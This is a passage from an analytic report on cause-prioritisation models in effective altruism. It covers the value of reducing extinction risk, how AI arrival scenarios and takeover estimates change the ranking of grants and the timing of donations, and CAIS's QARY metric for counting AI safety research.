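Under this formula, the value of cutting this year's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is, which surprises many people. Suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this year's risk. It lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, and each avoided extinction saves about 1/r years, so the project is worth *f* years of the world's life. Halving this year's risk is worth half a year whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. When the risk is higher, the project removes more of it but saves a shorter future, and the two effects cancel. Ord, Adamczewski and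 Thorstad developed the models behind this result, and Thorstad used them to argue that pessimism about extinction weakens the case for trying to prevent it.

Most people who think that preventing extinction has astronomical value avoid this conclusion by assuming a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next century or so. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a study by Muñoz Morán for Rethink Priorities, gives an example. It assumes a yearly extinction risk of 0.2229% for a hundred years, or a one in five chance over the century, and 0.01% after that, with the world ending after 10,000 years at the latest. The world is then expected to last about 5,117 years. A project that halves the risk for the first five years raises this to about 5,145, a gain of 28.6 years.

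If the annual risk never falls below 0.2229%, the expected future is only about 450 years, and the same project adds 2.5 years to it. If the risk falls to one in a million a year and the world has no fixed end, the project adds about 4,500 years. The project removes the same amount of risk in all three cases. They differ only in how safe humanity becomes after the first century, and no funder has data on that.

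### How growth multiplies the stakes

These examples hold the value of each year constant. Muñoz Morán also lets it grow, since a later civilisation might be much larger or happier. He combines five patterns of growth with four paths the risk could take over time. He assumes that nothing has value after extinction and that a project removes a fraction of the existing risk. The table gives some of his results for a project that removes one ten-thousandth of the existing risk for five years, which is far less than one basis point in absolute terms. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023.

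| Path of the risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Growth that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

The project is worth about four hours of the world's life in the top left corner, and 54,600 years in the time of perils scenario with cubic growth, the pattern that earlier researchers used to model expansion into space.

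The assumptions about risk and growth in value reinforce each other. A time of perils makes the project about 18 times as valuable if each year's value stays constant, but about 160,000 times as valuable if value grows with the cube of time, because humanity then survives long enough for the growth to matter. A gradual decline in risk adds almost nothing with his default settings. A second dangerous period, such as an encounter with hostile aliens, reduces the value by only about a fifth.

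Muñoz Morán also varies how long the project's effect on the risk lasts. With constant value and constant risk, extending the effect from 5 to 50 years makes the project almost ten times as valuable, but extending it from 500 to 2,000 years adds only about 50%, since humanity may no longer exist to benefit. He doubts that many projects lower the risk for more than 50 years, because governments repeal laws, technology changes, and someone else would probably have done something similar in the meantime. Even within that limit, his estimates of the project's value range from less than an hour of the world's life to more than 500,000 years.

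The Cross-Cause Model assumes a time of perils for its catastrophic-risk funds. In May 2026, staff at Rethink Priorities said that this assumption makes calculations about the far future tractable, and that they wanted to represent the field in a way its own members would consider fair. They acknowledged that the risk might instead stay flat or rise and fall several times, and called the model's omission of these possibilities a weakness. It is a large weakness, because the assumption came from the people whose projects it favours and can change a project's value by five orders of magnitude in Muñoz Morán's results.

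### Whether smaller catastrophes have lasting effects

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the difference between peace and 99% dying is greater than the difference between 99% and everybody dying. Parfit thought the second difference was far greater, because the 1% who survived could rebuild, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Many arguments for putting extinction ahead of other disasters depend on this reasoning.

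Alexandrie and Eden accept the ethics and question the rebuilding. They define a long-term value ratio for any catastrophe:

long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

Extinction has a ratio of 1 because it kills everyone alive and prevents all future lives. If a pandemic kills 10% of people and the population soon recovers, the loss might be only 1% of all present and future lives, for a ratio of 0.1. If the population stays 10% smaller forever, the ratio is 1.

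The ratio also measures how much a small donor achieves per dollar if we also assume that governments care only about people alive now and have already funded work on every risk until the last dollar spent on each saves the same number of those people. The value of another dollar then differs between risks only because their long-run effects differ.

Recovery depends on how many children the survivors have, and the standard models disagree about that:

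- **Social norms.** If custom determines family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population stays permanently smaller by the same proportion, and the ratio is 1.
- **Limited natural resources.** In the model named after Thomas Malthus, survivors have more land and other resources each, become richer and have more children until the population recovers. The ratio is below 1.
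- **Wages and wealth.** In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use for modern fertility, survivors are richer but also earn higher wages, so time spent on children costs them more. With standard inputs, the population partly recovers from a loss of less than 13%, but a larger loss grows worse over time.

In the Barro-Becker model, preventing a catastrophe is most cost-effective relative to preventing extinction when the catastrophe would kill about 35% of people. A forum commentary on the published version of *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* puts the peak ratio at just under 2.4. Taken literally, that would make preventing such a catastrophe more than twice as cost-effective, but Alexandrie and Eden claim only that such cases could exist.

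The result is firmer for a catastrophe that destroys people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, each survivor has as much capital as before, earns the same wage and has no economic reason to change family size. The population stays at half its former level, and the ratio is 1. Alexandrie adds in a later summary that the population does not recover even in the Malthusian model if the catastrophe also destroys the same proportion of natural resources.

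If losing people and capital together has permanent effects, then so does adding them together. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and providing that person with an average share of the world's capital costs about $40,000, so both cost about $45,000 together. A $100 donation covers 0.0022 of that amount and would make the world's population permanently larger by 0.0022 parts in eight billion. Assuming 10²⁴ future lives, this would add 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for $100 spent on biosecurity is 2 × 10⁸ lives, about a thousand times lower.

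Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this calculation literally, since it requires the Barro-Becker model to hold for as long as humanity exists. They also note that Malthusian conditions could return, for example if AI lets machine labour and capital grow until energy or land runs short. But the calculation does show that cross-cause models treat long-term effects unevenly. In the data behind the Cross-Cause Model in March 2026, the effects of GiveWell's lifesaving work stop after a hundred years, while projects to prevent extinction get credit for every later generation. The hundred-year limit may be right for bed nets, but if the future is large enough, almost any permanent change looks enormously valuable, and the modeller decides which changes count as permanent.

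The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that governments have balanced their spending across risks. If Jones is right that rich countries spend far too little on AI risk even for their own citizens' sake, this assumption is wrong, and the next dollar spent against AI extinction may achieve much more than a dollar spent against a smaller disaster. Another difficulty, raised in the forum commentary, is that pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of mild, severe and deadly outbreaks together, so governments have no separate budget for each size of catastrophe and donors can't buy protection against only one. This overlap narrows the gaps between projects but doesn't show which is best.

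### Effects that fade and effects of unknown sign

Someone who cares equally about all generations can still have reasons to give distant effects less weight. One reason is wash-out, the possibility that an effect fades. A grant may lead to a safety law that a later government repeals, or prevent a disaster that somebody else would have prevented a few years later. Rethink Priorities also uses the term for the possibility that the future is smaller than the estimate assumes.

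Some donors also leave very long-term effects out of the calculation because of cluelessness, meaning that any guess about whether those effects are good or bad would be arbitrary. Suppose a grant delays advanced AI by a year. Its supporters can explain why that helps over the next decade. But the delay may also change which countries are powerful and what people value five hundred years later, and nobody can tell whether the result would be better or worse.

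The Cross-Cause Model divides the future into six periods: 0–4, 5–9, 10–19, 20–99, 100–499, and 500 or more years from now. Each worldview has a wash-out factor and a cluelessness factor for every period, where 1 counts the period in full and 0 leaves it out. A worldview can therefore represent an effect as lasting but of unknown sign, or as clearly good but short-lived. When the Cross-Cause Fund launched in May 2026, each period had only one discount, which could not distinguish a donor who thought the far future unpredictable from one who did not care about future people.

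Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example from the version with a single discount. It uses a worldview in which animals have no value and the six periods have weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. GiveWell's lifesaving effects are worth 11,706 in the first period, 910 in the second, 325 in the third and 65 in the fourth. The weighted sum of these is about 12,900, and GiveWell's other effects bring its score to about 20,000. The AI fund scores 1.1 × 10³⁰, almost all of it from the last period.

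For the AI fund to score no higher than GiveWell, the weight on the last period would have to fall from 0.1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁷, a number too small for anyone to have an intuition about. A donor who ranks the funds by average outcome would therefore still favor the AI fund after lowering the weight to 0.01, and in practice would favor GiveWell only after setting it to 0.

Staff at Rethink Priorities acknowledged this when a reader asked. They use a mixture of worldviews to keep the far future from dominating the results. In May 2026, five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to anything more than a hundred years away.

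Another reader questioned whether the model was consistent, since it includes effects more than 500 years away but leaves out the effects of cage-free egg campaigns on ants and termites in the soil. These campaigns change how much land farmers use, which affects huge numbers of these insects, but the model omits this because nobody knows whether the effects are good or bad. The staff replied that researchers already have methods for estimating the long-run value of reducing extinction risk, and that people in the field at least agree that reducing it is good, because they think the end of civilisation would be bad. A third participant would instead have modelled neither. The staff called that understandable and suggested setting the last two periods to zero.

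### Discounting for growing uncertainty

Between full weight and none, David Bernard tried to measure how quickly forecasts become less reliable. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, he treats each estimate as a noisy signal and combines it with a prior belief that the project has no effect. The noisier the signal, the less it should move the prior. The weight on an estimate for year *t* is:

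weight = 1 ÷ (1 + noise in year t ÷ variance of the prior)

Bernard used data from eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. He predicted their later results from their earlier ones, over gaps of up to 20 years, and compared the predictions with what happened. The noise in the predictions grew slowly as the gap lengthened. If it keeps growing at the same rate, an estimate should be discounted to 10% of its original value after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168 years.

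In the thousand-year example, this discount reduces the value of a basis point from 800 million life-years to about 140 million. That would matter in a close comparison, but the discount has much less effect if humanity settles space. Bernard's weight eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, while a population spreading at constant speed grows with the cube of time. Between the years 1,000 and 1,000,000, the weight falls by a factor of about 950 and the population grows by a factor of a billion. A donor who accepts his central estimate and expects lasting expansion should still find most of the value in the far future.

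Bernard acknowledges that the estimate is fragile. His data are consistent with no growth in noise. The weight reaches 10% after 68 years if the growth speeds up over time, and after 13,276 years if it slows down. He also extrapolates a trend from 20 years of evidence to thousands of years, and from cash grants to the survival of humanity.

People who give weight to the far future can also object to the prior. Bernard assumes that a person with no information is equally unsure about a project's effects next year and in a thousand years. If the range of possible effects grows with time, as it surely does for extinction, the prior should widen too. If the prior widens as fast as the noise in forecasts, the weight given to those forecasts never falls. Bernard accepts this point, and also that a bell curve centred on zero may describe AI's effects poorly, since some people expect AI to go either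 very well or very badly.

The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues from cases similar to his trials that the measurable effects of charitable projects fade to nothing within years or decades, so reductions in extinction risk probably do too. The post supports the CCM's thousand-year cutoff for this reason. Those who give the far future full weight object that such cases are the wrong comparison for extinction. The benefit of a cash grant fades as other families catch up, but an extinct civilisation could never catch up with one that survived. On their view, the benefit of survival lasts until something else destroys humanity, and the formula already includes that risk as *r*.

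This reply is strong for a project that prevents an extinction, but weaker for an ordinary grant, whose effect on the risk may fade long before it makes any difference. Bernard answers that his method covers both cases, because even the expected benefits of a project against extinction have to be forecast year by year. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a forum response to the series in which his study appeared, argues that some work on existential risk may still be valuable under many different assumptions, and that critics have not yet established what the best alternatives are.

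Rethink Priorities has said it may add a discount like Bernard's to the Cross-Cause Model, calculated separately for each year. The model currently gives year 501 and year 1,000,000, both in its last period, the same weight.

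## How AI scenarios change the ranking of grants

A grant's value also depends on what happens in AI before the grant has had time to work. A two-year fellowship for new safety researchers does little if companies build transformative AI next year, while an emergency plan for that scenario is of little use if transformative AI takes another twenty years. Two funders who agree about what a grant would do and what survival is worth can still rank the grant differently because they expect different AI scenarios.

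### What differs between scenarios

The date when advanced AI arrives determines how long a grant has to produce results. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares three dates by which AI systems might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that student outreach and support for state candidates who may later win national office suit the later dates, while detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques suit 2027.

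The date of automation also affects who else is working on the problem. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, governments will have had little time to fund safety work, so each extra researcher adds a larger share of the total effort. By 2045, others may have solved the problem, or at least many more people may be working on it. Chinese companies may also be in the lead by then, and a safety community whose contacts are mostly at American labs would have less influence over them.

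Whether grants should target early or late AI scenarios depends partly on how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, most of the danger comes from AI arriving before anyone has finished the work, so grants that prepare for early arrival reduce risk the most. If it is very hard, early arrival may be hopeless, and grants do more good in later scenarios, where humanity still has a chance.

A modeller who combines three AI arrival dates with three levels of difficulty has nine scenarios, and must estimate the probability of each scenario and the effect of every grant in it. Most published models use fewer scenarios.

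### A worked example

Suppose two grants cost the same. Grant A pays for a training programme, and grant B pays for emergency safety measures at AI companies. The invented figures below show how many basis points of existential risk each grant removes if transformative AI arrives early, in the middle, or late.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of scenario | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |
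| Grant A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| Grant B | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The totals come from multiplying each effect by the probability of its scenario:

A: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.61

B: 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75

If the funder moves 0.1 of probability from early to middle arrival, grant A leads by 0.66 to 0.58. A overtakes B when the probability of early arrival falls to about 0.24, or to about 0.21 if the lost probability goes to late arrival instead. Forecasters often disagree about AI by more than the six or nine percentage points needed to put A ahead, so B's lead isn't very reliable.

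Many models combine the scenarios in a single figure. In the CCM, for instance, users enter one estimate of the proportion of AI risk that a successful project removes, whenever AI arrives. Two experts who agree about grant B's effect in every scenario could still give different estimates of the risk it removes, such as 0.75 and 0.58 basis points, because they disagree about when AI will arrive. A funder who sees only these figures could mistake this for a disagreement about the grant. The funder also can't update either figure when forecasts change without going back to the experts.

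Planning only for the most likely date puts the two grants in the wrong order. Grant A beats grant B by 1.0 to 0.3 in the middle scenario, but B has the higher total because it gets most of its value from a less likely scenario that still has a 30% chance.

Even a correct ranking may not tell a funder which grant to make first. Suppose the funder can afford both A and B but must delay one until the early period has passed. If the delayed grant loses only its effect in the early scenario, delaying A loses 0.15 expected basis points and delaying B loses 0.6, so B should go first. B should still go first when the probability of early arrival is 0.2, even though A then has the higher total.

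This favours urgent work as long as the other work can wait. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a forum post about uncertainty over AI's arrival, adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives sooner. But training programmes and new organisations need years to mature. If postponing A also eliminated its whole effect in the middle scenario, the delay would lose 0.6 basis points at the lower probability of early arrival, compared with 0.4 for postponing B, so A should go first.

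### When the stakes differ

The example assumed that avoiding a catastrophe is worth the same whenever AI arrives. If it isn't, the funder has to multiply each effect by the value of avoiding a catastrophe in that scenario, as well as by the scenario's probability. With the original probabilities, A overtakes B if avoiding a catastrophe is worth more than 1.5 times as much in the middle scenario as in the other two.

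Forethought's Mia Taylor and William MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. They treated nearly all of the future's value as coming from a "near-best" outcome, and estimated the chance of one by multiplying four probabilities:

- No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of almost all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, does lasting damage.
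- Enough people with good values have power.
- Society avoids major mistakes in reflecting on those values and in reaching compromises between them.

MacAskill gets 0.044 for arrival in 2027, about 0.068 for 2035 (0.865 × 0.97 × 0.195 × 0.416) and 0.043 for 2045. Taylor gets 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14 for the same years, although her inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16.

Taylor and MacAskill both rate AI arrival in 2035 highest, largely because of who might take power. If AI arrives in 2027, rapid progress could help a small group in the United States seize control. Assuming the United States is dominant, Taylor puts the risk of such a coup at 22% for arrival in 2027 and 7% for arrival in 2045. But she thinks the chance of China gaining a decisive advantage rises from 10% for arrival in 2027 to 50% for 2045, and both she and MacAskill think extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely under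 Chinese dominance. Readers with a different view of either country's politics could rank the dates differently.

These values can serve as the stakes in the worked example, with 2027, 2035 and 2045 as the early, middle and late dates. Grant B still leads, by about 10%, with Taylor's values, while grant A leads by about 1% with MacAskill's, which is far too little to act on. The two colleagues agree about which date is best, but their values differ enough to change the ranking.

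Taylor's values are several times higher than MacAskill's, but choosing one set over the other doesn't change the ranking of two grants against takeover, since it scales both grants' value equally. The choice matters more when comparing such grants with work to improve the future if humanity survives, such as preventing coups. If survival brings only 7% of the value of the best future, as MacAskill estimates for 2035, that work could add a lot of value. But it helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely when AI arrives later. Forethought therefore tentatively recommends that people doing this work focus on scenarios where AI arrives around 2045.

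Forethought's advice on reducing takeover risk differs for labour and money. Taylor estimates that a given reduction in takeover risk is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. People who already know the field can probably make up that difference by working on the 2027 scenario, because few others could contribute in time. Funders probably can't, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027.

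This advice leaves out how likely each date is, so a funder who is nearly sure AI will arrive by 2027 should still prepare for that. Forethought also calls the work a rough research note. Taylor and MacAskill had expected later arrival to be better, and they write that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day.

### When the important decisions happen

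People will make important decisions both before and after a certain kind of AI arrives, so its arrival may be the wrong date to plan around. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post, proposes a distribution of when those decisions will happen. It uses rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put 15% of the decisions' total importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that.

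The post then adjusts for how much one person's work can change the decisions in each period. Work counts three times as much if the important decisions come before 2029 as it does if they come in 2029–2036, because fewer people are working on the problem and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. Work for the period after 2036 counts a third as much as work for 2029–2036. Multiplying the shares by these factors and rescaling to 100% gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, which moves the period before 2029 from least important to most important.

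The post applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would then make them 40% more effective each year until 2036. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven ordinary years of work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect. Using Greenblatt's shares without the adjustment, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the adjustment, starting immediately scores about 87 and the degree about 60.

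The early multiplier is 3, but any value above 1.2 would change the answer, so the conclusion is fairly robust for somebody who accepts Greenblatt's shares. The multipliers themselves are poorly supported. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and according to the post itself, they may be totally wrong.

A funder should also avoid counting the same advantage twice. In the worked example, the 2 basis points that grant B removes under early arrival should already include any benefit from working in a less crowded field. Multiplying that figure by 3 would count the benefit again.

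### How AI affects grants to other causes

Models that compare causes also have to estimate how AI will affect the value of grants for bed nets and animal welfare campaigns. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities cut the score of every fund outside AI risk by 40% to account for the chance that an AI catastrophe would end the benefits and the chance that AI would make the work less effective or unnecessary. A staff member informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI labs, then chose 40% based on their answers and his own judgement.

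One reader doubted that animal welfare should get 46% of the money when AI might soon make current projects pointless. Rethink Priorities replied that the funds know about AI and can change what they support, and that AI might even help, for instance by making it much cheaper to monitor farm conditions. The reader suspected that organisations would adapt less easily than that, and that people working on biological risks could move to new projects more easily than people in animal welfare.

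The staff accepted that biological risk might deserve a different discount. Some routes to an AI catastrophe involve engineered diseases, so stockpiling protective equipment could also reduce AI risk. The staff also thought the exact percentage mattered less than separating two effects the discount combined: a project doing less good, and a project becoming less likely to do any good. Those effects could also differ by period and cause.

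According to Rethink Priorities, raising the discount to 90% would barely change AI's share. It would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to biological and nuclear work.

A fund that keeps 10% of its score instead of 60% becomes six times less attractive compared with AI work, but a factor of six rarely decides where the money goes in this model. In the example from the previous section, where the worldview gives some weight to the far future, the AI fund already scores more than 10²⁵ times as high as GiveWell. Donors who ignore the far future or penalise projects that will probably achieve nothing may still avoid AI work after the discount. Diminishing returns and the method of combining worldviews also limit how much the allocation moves. The reply shows that the allocation doesn't depend much on the discount, but it doesn't show that 40% is the right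 figure.

A uniform discount also can't change the order of the funds it applies to. If bed nets score twice as high as a cage-free campaign before the discount, they still do afterwards, even if AI is far more likely to disrupt one than the other.

By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had replaced the discount with a multiplier for each fund and modelled extinction separately. A multiplier below 1 means AI is expected to make the fund less cost-effective, perhaps by undermining its approach or doing the same work without it. A multiplier above 1 means AI is expected to make the fund more cost-effective, for example by speeding up research.

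Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI leaves a health fund's work unchanged, a 30% chance that it doubles the fund's effect and a 20% chance that it makes the work useless. The multiplier is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1

The old method could only lower this fund's score, but here the expected effect is a 10% gain.

Modelling extinction separately makes sense because it reduces the benefits of some projects more than others. If there is a 10% chance of extinction ten years from now, a bed net that might otherwise give a child 60 more years of life loses, in expectation, 10% of the last 50 years, or about 8% of its benefit. A cash grant that a family spends within two years loses almost none of its benefit.

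The new multiplier is still an average over scenarios, so a fund that AI will certainly improve by 10% gets the same 1.1 as the health fund, which has a one in five chance of becoming useless. That difference may matter a great deal to a risk-averse donor. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* describes AI's effect on each fund as a fixed input across worldviews, so the worldviews can disagree about animals, risk and future generations but not about that effect. Donors who use the public tool can enter their own assumptions.

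### Giving now or later

AI scenarios also affect when a funder should spend. An older forum model, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, compares spending now with saving. Spending now makes it more likely that enough safety research exists if AI arrives soon, while saved money earns a return and can pay for more research if AI arrives later.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder with $4 billion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over AI developers, or save. Research and influence together make the funder more prepared, and the chance of success rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model treats each possible arrival year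 as a scenario, multiplies the chance of success if AGI arrives that year by the probability that it does, and adds up the results.

The main inputs were Cook's guesses:

- Savings grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%.
- Doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research.
- Influence over developers loses half its value in about 2.8 years.
- A 2% yearly discount covers other disasters and anything else that might make the work useless.

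The table shows the share of its capital that the funder should spend each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of success | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

If the problem is harder, the funder should spend faster when AI is close but more slowly when it is far off. With a hard problem and plenty of time, the funder starts on the flat part of the curve, where extra preparation achieves little, and does better by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part. The spending schedule also matters much less in that case. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises the expected chance of success by 39% if the problem is of medium difficulty and AI arrives around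 2030, but by less than 2% if the problem is hard and AI arrives around 2050.

The table is more useful for its direction than for its exact percentages. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Its estimate of what extra money achieves is also very optimistic. Increasing the $4 billion by a tenth, or $400 million, raises the expected chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%. That is 375 basis points per $1 billion, while the surveys Clatterbuck cited suggest 0.1 to 10. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its poor treatment of safety research that others fund, which matters most if AI arrives late.

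*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, a model from May 2026, needs only a forecast of the arrival date. It starts from a donor who would give equal amounts each year until AI makes money irrelevant, if the date were known. Early gifts have time to build on one another, while later gifts benefit from better information, so the donor spreads them out. With equal chances of five and ten years, the donor plans to give half the money over five years and half over ten. That comes to 15% of the original sum each year for five years, then 5% a year if AI still hasn't arrived. In general:

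share given in year *t* = Σ P(arrival in year T) ÷ T, summed over every T from *t* onwards

With a median forecast of seven years until transformative AI, the donor gives about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. The donor should recalculate before each gift, because every year without transformative AI changes the forecast.

The model leaves out investment returns. A commenter objected that funds specialising in AI shares might return 50% to 100% a year, judging by their record. The reply was that investors already know that record, so current prices should reflect it, and that shares with an unusually good three to five years have tended to do worse afterwards. Including investment growth would change little at the 5% return the model's creator expects.

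MacAskill expects far higher returns. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he argues that investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times. He thinks philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI, when they could pay for AI researchers without having to find and train people. He considers the case for saving much weaker for small donors, and he worries that the plan could fail if learning to give well takes years of practice that AI labour can't shorten.

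Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, suggests that a large donor give 30% to 50% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Its *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested such a donor might give 5%. Manifund argues that most future donors who take AI seriously already own AI shares, so their wealth will grow along with that of a donor who waits. If impact depends on a donor's share of all funding, waiting could reduce it. A donor's $1 billion could be half of this year's total, but if it grew to $10 billion while the total reached $1 trillion a year, it would be about 1%.

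The second total assumes that donors are waiting to give $100 billion a year at today's prices. That seems high, since Pollard valued the whole pledge by Anthropic's co-founders at $112 billion. But even at $10 billion a year, the patient donor's share would fall from half to about 9%. Manifund's assumption about impact matters more. If AI labour lets philanthropists use a trillion dollars nearly as well as a billion, a small share of a much larger total could do more good than half of a small one.

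There are also practical reasons to give early. Manifund points out that new organisations need time to find the right work and earn trust, and that funders learn from the results of earlier grants. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, so donors who can act quickly should start neglected projects before it comes. However, a donor commenting on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* regretted putting money into an account that could give only to registered charities, because a year later the best opportunities seemed to be outside them.

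Whether to give now or wait also depends on what the donor thinks is at stake. According to one comment on the forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. If so, aiming for the best of them may matter more than preventing extinction, and a donor might have more influence over which one happens by waiting. A donor who mainly fears extinction has less reason to wait, since the money may come too late.

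Saving in AI shares also carries risks that an average return does not show. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could hit many funders at once. Something similar has happened before. More than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted in effective altruism belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks of their publication.

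In an invented case, AI shares have an equal chance of growing tenfold or losing 80% of their value. On average, $1 becomes $5.10. But suppose other donors hold the same shares, and a dollar does a tenth as much good when they are ten times richer and five times as much when they are five times poorer. The expected good from waiting is then:

0.5 × 10 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 1

That is the same as giving $1 today. A comment in Chen's post suggests money might be worth much less after a crash, perhaps because AI would be less of a threat. If a dollar did only as much good then as it does today, the expected good from waiting would fall to 0.6.

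Rethink Priorities also sees a case for saving, at least for donors who don't mind risk. It thinks transformative AI could plausibly arrive within a decade and bring large investment returns and new opportunities to give. Its rule of thumb is to give at least 2% to 8% over the whole period before transformative AI, mostly towards the end, and to increase donations if it does not arrive. Donors should give more now if they are concerned about AI safety or think transformative AI is unlikely within a decade.

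| Source | What the advice assumes | Suggested giving |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer | One funder who cares only about making AGI go well | 5% to 35% of capital each year |
| *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* | Median arrival in seven years, no investment returns | About 20% in the first year, then less |
| MacAskill's draft, as reported by Manifund | Very high returns and useful AI labour later | About 5% before the end of 2029 |
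| Manifund | Much more money from other donors later | 30% to 50% before the end of 2029 |
| Rethink Priorities | Transformative AI plausible within a decade | At least 2% to 8% in total before it arrives |

These figures cover different periods and donors, but the gap between them is still large, since 8% over ten years is less than 1% a year. Much of the gap comes from the models' different assumptions about what money can do after transformative AI arrives. In Cook and Corlouer's model, money left over at that point is worthless to the funder, so saving makes sense only as a way to spend more on safety beforehand. A donor who also cares about poverty or animals could still use the money afterwards if humanity survives and the investments keep their value.

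## Comparing research and training programmes within AI safety

A funder who has decided to give to AI safety this year may still have to choose between a university group and a research prize. They can compare how much safety research each one leads to without estimating how much that research changes the risk or how valuable that change is.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) took this approach in models it commissioned in 2023. Its modellers thought that estimates in basis points would need strong assumptions about how research affects the final outcome. Organisers can count participants and ask what they work on, and they can learn fairly quickly whether a change to a programme helped. But the models include only the value of research, so training for politicians, lobbyists or military leaders scores zero, however much it reduces the risk.

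### How the models count research

One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist is at peak productivity, does the work now, and studies a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs.

The models convert other research into this unit with weights. A professor's hour counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or PhD student counts as a tenth of one. A researcher with twice the average ability counts double. CAIS rated research on trojans (hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in an AI model) as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and research on keeping AI systems from seeking power as a hundred times as relevant. For each participant:

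QARYs = role × ability × (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI, added up over 60 years)

The benefit of a programme is its participants' total minus what they would have produced without it.

In CAIS's simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, and those who do work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the programme, they would study something irrelevant to safety. Each undergraduate produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs on average, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

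This example leaves out the time discount, which in the full models reduces the value of research by 20% for each year it is delayed. CAIS argued that new research topics tend to grow exponentially at first, so early researchers have more influence on the field. If work on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models compute their answers) had begun a year earlier, that field might now have 20% more researchers. The modellers also thought 30% was plausible, but acknowledged that others expect the best safety work to need more advanced AI models.

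The choice of discount rate matters most for students. A student entering the third year of university would finish a PhD in about eight years. If research loses 20% of its value each year, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, a year of research today is worth only 0.23 years of that later research. The two assumptions give values that differ by a factor of 26.

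### The 2023 results

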